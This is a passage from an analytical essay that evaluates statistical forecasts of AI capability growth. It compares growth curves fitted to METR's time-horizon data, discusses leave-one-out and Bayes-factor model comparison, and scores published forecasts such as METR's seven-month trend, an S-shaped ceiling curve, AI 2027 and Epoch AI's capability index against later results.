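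Pimpale and colleagues also warn that some test periods were only two months long. Such short tests give little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead, and almost none about how forecasts perform when developers change their methods. Nearly all the data come from systems improved mainly through initial training, before developers began to rely heavily on extended reasoning. To forecast agent benchmarks in January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues chose date as the input and Elo as the intermediate measure. This combination came second in the backtest, but its data were available for almost all frontier systems, whereas developers no longer publish how much compute most of those systems use.

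A forecaster could still reasonably prefer date as a predictor for short-range forecasts of frontier performance, because it did well in this test and requires no estimate of compute. But the result is too uncertain to shift the odds much between the two kinds of model, and it comes from a period when compute was growing.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

If a backtest gives a compute model the amount of compute that developers actually used later, it tests a conditional forecast, which predicts the score a system will reach with a given amount of compute. An unconditional forecast of what AI systems will be able to do in 2029 also requires predicting how much compute developers will use.

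Nearly all the comparisons described here gave the causal model the true later values of its inputs, although, as Nagy and colleagues note, anyone who uses production to forecast costs must first forecast production. Epoch AI also uses the actual scale of the systems it predicts, as do van Adrichem and colleagues. In the study by Pimpale and colleagues, the compute-based methods used the true compute of the later systems and still did worse than the date-based method in two of the three rows. Without that information, they would probably have done even worse.

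The problem is greatest for measures that exist only after a system's release. The first principal component did best in the test on all systems, but to calculate it for a later system, Pimpale and colleagues needed that system's results on the other five benchmarks. This method is good for filling in a missing score, but nobody could use it to forecast the scores of a system that doesn't exist yet.

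The size of the advantage depends on how hard the input is to predict. Suppose that, in an invented backtest of time horizons, a compute model typically misses by 0.5 doublings when it has the true compute, and a date trend misses by 0.8. On the estimates of Whitfill and colleagues, horizons grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If forecasts of compute are typically wrong by one doubling, they add an error of 0.89 doublings. When the two sources of error are independent, their squares add up, so the compute model's total error is

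√(0.5² + 0.89²) = 1.02 doublings

The compute model predicts better than the date trend when given actual compute (the conditional test), but worse when compute must also be forecast (the unconditional test). To match the date trend, the forecaster would have to predict compute to within about 0.7 doublings, a factor of 1.6. If compute doubles ten times over the forecast period, the predicted growth rate would have to be within about 7% of the actual rate.

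The conditional test is the right one for some users. A developer planning a training run chooses how much compute to use and wants to know what performance to expect from it. A government considering a limit on compute has a similar question. Lafond and colleagues make the same distinction for technology costs. They consider Moore's law just as good as Wright's, and more convenient, for forecasts of business as usual. If production really does drive costs down, Wright's law can also help with policy, because it predicts how costs would respond to a change in production.

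An unconditional backtest must predict compute using only information available at the cut-off date. Extending the past trend in compute would give almost the same forecast as a date trend. A fair test would therefore use projections that companies or analysts published at the time, and would test those projections together with the equation. AI compute has grown steadily, so there have been few opportunities for such a test. Other technologies might provide more, particularly those whose production growth varied sharply, such as magnesium.

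Even when a backtest is meant to test only the equation, using the true later value of an input can make the equation look too accurate. Lafond and colleagues point out that cost can also affect production, because a lower price may increase demand. An unexpected fall in cost would then raise later production, so a backtest that used the true production figures would include information about the cost that Wright's law was supposed to predict. AI has a similar problem if developers spend more on training because of promising results. Part of the later compute is then a consequence of progress, and a model that receives it as an input will look better at forecasting than it is. A tester could reduce this problem by using the compute that developers had planned before they saw the results.

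## Competing curves fitted to the same time-horizon data

METR publishes the results of AI systems' attempts at its tasks, so outside statisticians can fit their own models to the data behind the time-horizon plot. Some have tried different growth curves, and others have looked for better ways to measure the horizons. The conclusions each analysis can support depend on which data its author withheld for testing.

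### Four growth curves with nearly equal scores

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, replaced METR's two-step procedure with a single item-response model. The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, but it applies to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the ability of the AI system, d is the difficulty of the task, and a is the task's slope.

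METR's method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In Moss's model, average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, but any task can be easier or harder than its length suggests. The estimated scatter is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI systems as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

The growth curve determines ability. Each system's θ is the height of the curve at its release date plus a random deviation, since two systems released on the same day needn't be equally good. Because difficulty is linear in the logarithm of time, a straight line for ability means exponential growth in time horizons. Moss fitted four curves and left the rest of the model unchanged:

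| Curve for ability | Constants | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Exponential |
| Quadratic | 3 | Superexponential |
| Power law | 3 | Slower or faster than exponential, depending on the exponent |
| Saturating | 4 | Levels off at a ceiling |

The data ran up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The four curves' leave-one-out scores differed by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.067 for every curve. (Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.) Yet the curves' forecasts are years apart. Under the straight line, horizons double every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), while the saturating curve almost never reaches a horizon of even one month. Other researchers have also argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

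The power law gives exponential growth when its exponent is 1 and slower growth when the exponent is smaller. Moss found that the data did not support the slower growth. But the saturating curve, which must eventually slow down, scored about as well as the others, so the finding against slower growth holds only within the power-law family.

Moss also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior distribution for that date barely differed from the prior. Curves that reach infinity at different dates can be nearly identical over the few years of data if their other constants also differ, so the scores contain almost no information about the date.

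Moss concludes that "your priors rule here," meaning that the choice between growth curves depends mainly on their prior odds. Moss calculated no marginal likelihoods, so the post contains no posterior model probabilities. A forecaster who initially thought superexponential growth twice as likely as exponential growth would have little reason to change that view based on these scores.

The parameter priors deserve more suspicion than Moss gives them. AI coding assistants chose them, and Moss thought they looked reasonable. Moss didn't test how much they affected the results, expecting them to matter little with so much data. That is a fair expectation for the abilities and difficulties, which can be estimated well from the large number of attempts, but not for the singularity date. A forecast of that date would mostly reflect the prior the assistants chose.

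### Why a lead of 6 points is not odds of 403 to 1

Scores of this kind are sums of logarithms, but exponentiating the largest gap (e⁶ ≈ 403) does not show that the best curve is 403 times as probable as the worst. Unlike a Bayes factor, a leave-one-out score excludes the early predictions that depend heavily on the parameter priors.

The earlier example of straight and curved trends shows how much this matters. With plenty of data and a prior on the curvature c at least three standard errors wide, the curved trend leads by about 6 points on the leave-one-out score if the estimate of c is 3.74 standard errors from zero. The Bayes factor in favour of curvature still depends on how wide the prior is:

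| Prior width τ | Leave-one-out lead for the curve | Bayes factor for the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3s | 6 | 172 |
| 10s | 6 | 102 |
| 100s | 6 | 11 |
| 1,000s | 6 | 1.1 |

In this example, no width gives a Bayes factor above about 180, so 403 is impossible. Moss's curves differ in more complicated ways, but the same objection applies.

The lead could also be partly luck. Moss reports a standard error for each curve's score, but as in the coin example, the relevant figure is the standard error of the difference between two scores. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) calculates it from the paired results for the n observations:

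standard error of the lead = √n × standard deviation of the n differences in log score

Pairing matters because a surprising result worsens every curve's score. This makes the individual scores noisy, but the effect largely cancels out in the difference between two curves' scores. In the paper's example, two models predict whether households will stop using wells that contain arsenic. One leads by 10.2 points with a standard error of 5.1, mainly because the other predicts 10 to 15 households badly. The lead is only two standard errors from zero, yet exponentiating it would give odds of about 27,000 to 1.

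For the growth curves, suppose there are 4,000 results, one for each pairing of an AI system with a task. A lead of 6 points is then an average of 0.0015 per result. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the lead has a standard error of 6.3 and can't be distinguished from noise, but with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error is 1.3 and the lead is substantial. We can't tell from Moss's separate standard errors which standard deviation is closer to the true one.

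Even the paired standard error would probably be too small. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) notes that the usual standard error often understates the uncertainty. Moss's curves also make very similar predictions about the past, and when two models do so, the errors in the estimated difference are skewed. The same paper shows that in some situations this skew persists however much data the analyst collects.

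### What a leave-one-out score leaves out

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the observation left out could be a single attempt, an AI system's results on one task, or all the data on one AI system.

Moss doesn't say what counts as one observation. It is most likely a task result, meaning either one attempt or one system's record on one task, because the model predicts success on tasks and standard software treats each row of the data as an observation unless the analyst groups the rows. If so, the scores are a very weak test of the growth curves.

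To see why, suppose two curves disagree by half a doubling about a system's time horizon. Systems typically scatter around either curve by one doubling, and the system's results on other tasks fix its horizon to within about half a doubling. When the analyst hides one task result, the model combines the curve with those other results, weighting each by its precision. The curve gets a fifth of the weight:

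0.5² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.2

The two versions' estimates of the system's horizon therefore differ by only 0.1 doublings, or 7%. With the logistic curve from the first section and β = 1, this difference changes the predicted chance of success on the hidden task by less than two percentage points. The score mostly measures how well the model accounts for differences between tasks, which all four versions do in the same way.

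If the analyst hid all of a system's results together, the model would have to predict them from the curve, and the full half-doubling difference between the curves would affect the score. When one curve is right and the other is off by half a doubling, the right one scores better by an average of 0.125 points per hidden system, or 2.5 points over 20 systems. This would be a better test, but still a weak one. A later system on which the curves differ by two doublings would add 2 points, as much as 16 of the earlier systems.

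Aki Vehtari's *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid* (2018) recommends choosing between leaving out single observations and leaving out whole groups based on how the data arose and which parts are exchangeable. *Cross-validation for hierarchical models* describes how to leave out one group at a time. METR's results are grouped both by AI system and by task family, a set of similar tasks.

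A held-out score is evidence only of how well a model predicts the kind of data withheld. Withholding task results tests how well the model fills gaps in a table of known systems and tasks. Withholding task families tests whether the way it models difficulty carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Testing a growth curve requires withholding AI systems, and testing it as a forecast requires withholding every system released after some date.

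### Withholding task families

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 METR note by the statistician Alexander Barry, withheld whole task families. The newest AI systems were succeeding at most of METR's tasks, which had made their horizons more sensitive to the choice of statistical model. METR had just removed a penalty that its software had mistakenly applied, which made each success curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

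The logistic curve has a related weakness. It predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the estimated 50% horizon of a strong system. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

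METR fitted 11 alternatives to its usual model and compared how well they predicted held-out results. It held out each AI system's attempts at one whole family of similar tasks at a time, because the system's results on some tasks in a family could have helped predict its results on the others. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system had the lowest error on both measures. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently added more noise than information.

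METR's figures imply a 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 of about 8 hours 20 minutes with the shared slope, compared with 11 hours 59 minutes under the usual model. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the usual model's estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public research tasks.

Errors in the task lengths probably also inflate the usual estimate for Opus 4.6. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers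 it very uncertain, and says that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates within its wide intervals. It still regards the selection of tasks as the largest source of error.

These corrections matter for growth curves because they affect the newest systems most. Lowering the last point from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes removes 0.65 doublings, or about 2.6 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The steepest superexponential curve in the earlier table was only about three months ahead of an exponential after four doublings, so a defensible change in how METR measures the horizons could create or remove most of that lead.

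Nguyen and Fithian took the shared-slope curve as their baseline and tried to improve on it, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The baseline assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of its length. Their first model lets the relation bend:

log odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Each AI system has its own α, but all systems share β and the rising curve f. The second model also gives each task its own difficulty, lets tasks in the same family be unusually hard or easy together, and accounts for the tendency of a system's repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. If attempts were independent, as the baseline assumes, about 60% of system-task pairs should show all successes or all failures, but 83% did. An analyst who counts eight such attempts as eight independent pieces of evidence will overstate any lead in log score.

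They divided the 79 task families into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. They evaluated the predictions with the log score, the Brier score, and one score each for the 50% and 80% horizons. The horizon scores add a penalty when a system fails a task shorter than its estimated horizon or succeeds at a longer one. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for such a failure and 0.2 for such a success. They calculated each score under three task weightings, giving 12 measures.

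Both of their models beat the baseline on all 12 measures, and the baseline beat METR's original model on 11. The measures overlap heavily, so these wins are much weaker evidence than wins on 12 independent measures would be. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the interval around the second model's gain included zero.

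The improvement arises because longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose almost in a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

These fits don't test the growth curve, because they don't use release dates. The improved measurements could still change the shape of a trend fitted to them. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, match their second model's ability estimates with an R² of 0.996, which is closer than the match to that model's own horizons. A curve fitted to METR's points may therefore describe growth in ability better than growth in the length of tasks that systems can complete.

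Other researchers found less of a kink. Moss judged a straight line to be a decent fit between difficulty and log time, though with wide scatter. *BRIDGE* (2026), which fits an item-response model to several benchmarks, also found a linear relation, and its estimated horizons double about every six months. Long-range forecasts depend on this relation as well as on the growth curve. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so any date for a 125-year horizon assumes that difficulty keeps rising with length in the same way far beyond the data. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. Withholding task families from the current suite could not test this assumption.

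The 80% horizon is even less certain from the same data. Moss argued that METR's figures were about ten times too high, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate at any given length. For one recent system, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's was about 5 minutes. Barry's separate Bayesian model, which used the same definition of the 80% horizon, gave figures about twice METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty, since only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap.

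### The bend in 2024

METR staff replied to Moss that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the four curves looked unlikely to fit the earlier years. They guessed that a straight line and a slightly superexponential power law would fit best over the whole period. When Moss added the older systems and refitted all four curves, the largest difference in leave-one-out scores shrank from about 6 points to about 3.

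The gap shrank even though the longer series has a visible kink, which Moss says no single smooth curve handles well. If the test relied heavily on the growth curves, several more years of data should have made them easier to separate. The result makes more sense if the scores measure how well individual task results are predicted, because those predictions depend mostly on each system's other results. Moss doubts that the early systems help with forecasting, because the kink falls roughly where the main dataset begins.

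A data science undergraduate who read the post then fitted a line with one break, which Moss had skipped because of the computing time. The model also allowed for errors in the human times. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times the slope before it. The student used stacking to combine this model with a straight line, and the line with the break received 64% of the weight. The student called this a lean rather than a clear win, because the two fitted almost equally well.

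Stacking chooses weights by how well the mixture of models predicts, so a weight of 64% does not mean that a model has a 64% posterior probability. If two models made identical predictions, every mixture of them would score the same and the weights would be arbitrary. If their predictions are nearly identical, small chance variations in the data can change the weights substantially.

The student's other comparison had a much clearer result. Moss had suggested describing the spread of human times on a task with a Weibull distribution, which is easier to justify in theory than the usual log-normal. The Weibull's leave-one-out score was 54 points worse than the log-normal's and 122 points worse than that of a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution. The withheld observations in this comparison were human times, which is what the distributions were meant to predict.

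Another analyst fitted a broken line directly to the horizons of frontier systems, then repeatedly refitted it after dropping a random fifth of the points. Half of the estimated breaks fell between late February and early May 2024, although one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. The broken line had a better BIC than a straight one. In the discussion, someone proposed a more explicitly Bayesian approach that starts with odds of, say, 4 to 1 for the straight line and multiplies them by the ratio of marginal likelihoods. The broken line would then need a Bayes factor above 4 to become the more probable model, and a Bayes factor can't be calculated from a stacking weight.

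Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves in a series of backtests, fitting them to earlier AI systems and predicting later ones. It used the logarithm of METR's time horizons and three other measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The curves included a straight line, a broken line, a quadratic, a power law and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Another option fitted separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning systems. For METR's data, the first fit used systems released up to January 2024. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their root-mean-square error up to six months ahead.

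Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems did best across METR's time horizons, the ECI and the mathematics index. Reasoning systems started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning systems. A single straight line did best on WeirdML, which allows a system only five attempts and no outside tools. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems appeared.

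Epoch AI also dropped single observations or blocks of data to see how easily the rankings could change, a check it describes as approximate and doesn't treat as a formal test. Several superexponential curves came close to the top-ranked curve on each measure, so Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate.

This is much better evidence about growth than Moss's scores, but the winning model benefits from hindsight about which change would matter. Nobody forecasting in January 2024 would have known to draw a separate line for reasoning systems, since OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, that September. The timing also fits imperfectly, because if the break came in early 2024, several non-reasoning systems were already on the faster trend. Epoch AI acknowledges that the "reasoning" label covers several changes that arrived within months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement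 learning and more computation when answering.

There is fairly strong evidence that growth sped up around 2024, at least in programming and mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it is still speeding up. A six-month backtest can hardly show whether it is. If horizons now double every four months and that rate holds, they will double 1.5 times in the next six months. If each doubling instead takes 5% less time than the one before, they will double 1.52 times, which makes the horizon only about 1% longer. After three years, they will have doubled 9 times in the first case and 11.7 times in the second, and the horizons will differ by a factor of six.

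## Published forecasts compared with later results

A forecast published before the outcome is the strictest held-out test because, unlike a backtest, it can't benefit from hindsight. Few forecasts of AI benchmark performance are both precise enough to score and old enough to check. The best-known ones mostly extend trends over time, and none predicts performance from compute alone, so their results are better evidence about which trend to extend than about whether to model compute.

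### METR's seven-month trend

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated a trend in which time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The extrapolation reaches month-long tasks, which METR counts as 167 working hours, in 2030. It also implies a horizon for every earlier month, so it can be compared with results before then.

The newest system in their data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with a horizon of about an hour. The table extends the trend from that system using the 207-day doubling time and compares it with later measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a revised task suite, so some systems have two measured horizons. All figures are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

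| AI system | Seven-month trend | Measured, original tasks | Measured, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 97–104 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 140–150 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 178–191 | – | about 720 (318–3,960) |

The trend forecast was too low every time. The forecasts for the original tasks are within METR's intervals, but all three for the revised tasks fall below them. However, the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the March 2026 correction, which METR found lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Lowering their intervals by the full 20% would bring both forecasts within them. The figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction, and even the alternative estimates of seven to eight hours in the previous section are more than twice the forecast.

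From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 97 days. METR's fits to systems released since 2024 also show faster growth, with a doubling time of 109 days on the original tasks and 89 on the revised ones.

In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors nevertheless argued that it had done well on its most important numbers, the long-run slope and the 2030 date. The same author put growth since the paper at about sixfold in nine months, whereas a seven-month doubling time gives 2.4-fold. The long-run slope can hold despite this faster growth, because a few high points at one end barely tilt a line through seven years of data. When METR fits one line to the whole period since 2019, the doubling time is still 196 days. But most of the points in the new fit were also in the old one, so the stable slope is weak evidence that the forecast succeeded.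 The forecast has to be tested on the later systems, which were well above the line.

Other forecasters who knew about the faster growth were also surprised. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a member of METR's staff recalled forecasting the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with ten months of the year left. This was a sign that the forecast might be too low, though the year-end figure could still fall within its range.

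A related forecast, about the time horizon of AI systems that answer without first writing out their reasoning, missed more clearly. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026, and their median prediction was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. They expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a rough range of 8 minutes to an hour for the system OpenAI released in September 2026, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. Even 8 minutes exceeds the 2028 forecast, although the estimate is imprecise because GPT-6 Astra solved so many of the tasks.

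*METR Time Horizons* (2026), by contrast, forecasts a slowdown. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027 because of the limit on rapid growth in reinforcement-learning spending described earlier. The argument is theoretical, but the forecast is specific enough that later results could show it to be wrong.

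### A curve with a ceiling

The best-known forecast of a plateau came from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February 2026. They used the horizons of 15 frontier systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here γ is the ceiling. The curve steepens until it reaches half of γ, its inflection point, and then flattens. METR had argued that an S-shaped fit would put this point far in the future. Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

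They compared curves by mean squared error, in squared minutes. Their S-shaped curve had an error of 27.37 and METR's exponential had 339.93. If an analyst treated the errors as bell-shaped, the S-shaped curve's lead in log-likelihood would be

(15/2) × ln(339.93/27.37) = 18.9

After AIC's deduction for its extra constant, the plateau curve would still lead by about 18, which would make a plateau look almost certain. Ge and colleagues warn against comparing the two errors because they tested both curves on the data used to fit them, and because the curves were fitted to different targets. METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimized errors in minutes.

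The second difference matters a great deal because a twofold miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 1,000 times as much squared error, measured in minutes, as a twofold miss on the original GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. The last few systems therefore account for almost all of the error in minutes, and a curve fitted to minimize that error has a built-in advantage.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the errors are weak evidence about the shape of growth. Ge and colleagues also fitted a two-part exponential model, which includes METR's single exponential as a special case. It should have done at least as well if fitted to the same target as METR's model, but its error was 2,874.67, more than eight times METR's, because they fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks.

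Ge and colleagues date the inflection point to 6 June 2025 but don't give the ceiling, which can be estimated from METR's measurements. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point, so the ceiling should be about twice that, or a little over 200 minutes. It can't be much lower, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was already at 173 minutes and the curve's typical error is only about five minutes.

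Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling, with 289 minutes on the original tasks. METR published the result on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but Ge and colleagues didn't include it. It is therefore held-out data for their curve, although it was already public when they published. The interval for Opus 4.5 extends well below 200 minutes, so that result alone doesn't refute the ceiling. METR's measurement of Opus 4.6, which followed on 20 February, 11 days after the paper, does refute it, at about 720 minutes with a lower limit of 318.

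In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander puts this forecast first in his list of exponentials that people mistook for S-shaped curves. He is right about the single curve, but Ge and colleagues said that they weren't trying to establish a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. The 2026 version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although it also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

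METR's seven-month trend did no better at predicting the same outcome. The table below compares three curves with the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6. The curve in the last row starts from Opus 4.5's result on the revised tasks and uses the 89-day doubling time, which METR published a week before Opus 4.6 came out.

| Curve | Last data used | Horizon implied for February 2026 | Miss, in doublings |
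|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend | February 2025 | 3.2 hours | 1.9 |
| S-shaped curve | November 2025 | at most about 3.4 hours | at least 1.8 |
| 89-day trend | November 2025 | 9.4 hours | 0.35 |

If the March correction lowered the Opus 4.5 estimate by the full 20%, the last forecast would drop to 7.5 hours and its error would rise to 0.7 doublings, still by far the smallest error.

These misses can also be converted to Bayes factors by assuming that measurement error and ordinary scatter between systems have a combined standard deviation of 1.2 doublings. The Opus 4.6 result then gives a Bayes factor of about 3.4 for the 89-day trend over the seven-month trend. Between the S-shaped curve and the seven-month trend, the factor is about 1.1, which is almost no reason to prefer either. The S-shaped curve's ceiling was wrong, as was the slow exponential that Ge and colleagues were criticising,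 and the two curves implied almost the same horizons until early 2026.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a causal explanation of the trend. In their account, developers first improved AI systems through more data and larger networks. As those gains slowed, training in step-by-step reasoning began to produce new ones. The two kinds of ability multiply:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

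B is base ability and R is reasoning ability, and each follows its own S-shaped curve over time. R is zero for systems without reasoning training. The constant γ₁ sets the overall scale, and γ₂ sets the contribution of reasoning.

To show how this could look exponential, Ge and colleagues analysed a simpler case, the product of k S-shaped curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, every factor grows exponentially, so the product grows as e^(kx), where x is time. As each factor levels off, the product's growth rate drops. After the last inflection point, the product is always at least a quarter of its maximum. Growth would continue only if another breakthrough added a new factor.

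The simplified theorem can't account for the faster growth in horizons around 2024. The logarithm of an S-shaped curve of this kind always bends downwards, as does a sum of such logarithms, so the product's growth rate can only fall. The full equation can produce a speed-up because R switches from zero to a positive value when reasoning systems appear, but the theorem doesn't cover that switch.

When Ge and colleagues fitted the full equation, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Results from before that date therefore can't be used to choose between the two models, although both predicted too low a result for Opus 4.6.

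The equation also limits how high the plateau can be. R is half its maximum at its inflection point, so further gains in reasoning can raise the horizon by less than a factor of two. Further gains in base ability are limited in the same way, so the ceiling is less than four times the June 2026 level. The seven-month trend implies a horizon of nearly five hours for that month, which would put the ceiling below 20 hours. It would probably be nearer 10, since base ability had been levelling off for 18 months. Opus 4.6's central estimate is already above 10 hours, but its interval is wide enough to be consistent with the model. The model's distinctive prediction is a slowdown in the second half of 2026, which METR's existing tasks are poorly suited to detect.

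### Scores forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts in early 2025, using release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings. They forecast two versions of each score because results depend heavily on elicitation, the work put into an AI system's tools, prompts and surrounding software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with their simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one.

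| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |

Their list of contributions gives slightly different figures for SWE-bench Verified, 55% and 85%.

The closest result for software came from Anthropic, which reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the high-elicitation forecast was about six points too high. On Cybench, Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn, about ten points above the high-elicitation forecast. But that system had ten attempts at each task, and its score on a single attempt would have been lower and closer to the forecast.

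In the backtest, the same method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points on other benchmarks. The forecasts for high elicitation missed by about as much as Pimpale and colleagues had reason to expect, even though they reached further ahead than many of the backtests. The forecasts for low elicitation are harder to score because they assumed agents wouldn't use extra computation to reason about their answers, and leading systems routinely did so by January 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative for this reason.

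The software forecast also assumed a maximum score of 100%, which was probably out of reach. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because AI systems often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those audited had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A system that solved every problem except these roughly 82 would score about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. The audit also found that frontier systems had seen some of the problems during training, which could push scores above 84%. A forecaster who extends an S-shaped curve toward 100% can therefore overestimate the maximum score even after correctly predicting how fast AI systems improve.

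Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, would be hard to prove wrong because it is so uncertain. They expected AI systems to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. For a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified, they gave a central date of March 2026 and a narrower interval, from October 2025 to September 2027.

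### *AI 2027* and its critics

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then AI research. In early 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, an event predicted for two years after publication would happen just over three years after publication.

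This grade is useful but less strict than a log score, because the scenario describes a single path without assigning probabilities to outcomes, and the project graded its own forecast. A slower pace in 2025 also doesn't delay every later event by the same proportion. If AI systems begin to speed up research, a small delay before that point can have a different effect from the same delay after it.

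The blogger titotal criticised the scenario's timeline model in June 2025, when there were few outcomes to check. He objected that the model lacked error bars for constants that strongly affected the forecast date. He also objected that its superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, makes the present time horizon almost irrelevant.

The arithmetic supports the second objection. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take no more than 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A horizon that starts at one hour reaches a working month of 167 hours after about 24 months, and one that starts at one second reaches it after about 39 months. Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 3,600 delays the forecast date by only 15 months, so measuring today's horizon more precisely does little to test the forecast.

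The curve also fits the past poorly, because it implies slower growth between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet than actually occurred. Extended backwards from a one-hour horizon in February 2025, it gives a horizon of three seconds in late 2017 and half a second in mid-2014. METR's January note mentions both values as possible for GPT-2, which came out in February 2019.

In their reply, the forecasters accepted some technical corrections and revised the model. They kept superexponential growth as a possibility for the conceptual reasons described earlier. They can also answer the backward test by supposing that the acceleration began recently. That defence is coherent, but it means the older data can't support the curve, so its probability has to be based on theory and on results after 2025.

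### Epoch AI's faster trend

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to estimate that the best score on its capability index, the ECI, rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI presented this as a description of the past, but the trend can be extended into a forecast.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 by definition, and GPT-6 Astra came out almost 13 months later. The best score should have reached 166 by then at 15 points a year, or 158 or 159 at the earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for the new system, so the faster trend was about one point too low and the slower trend more than eight points too low. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

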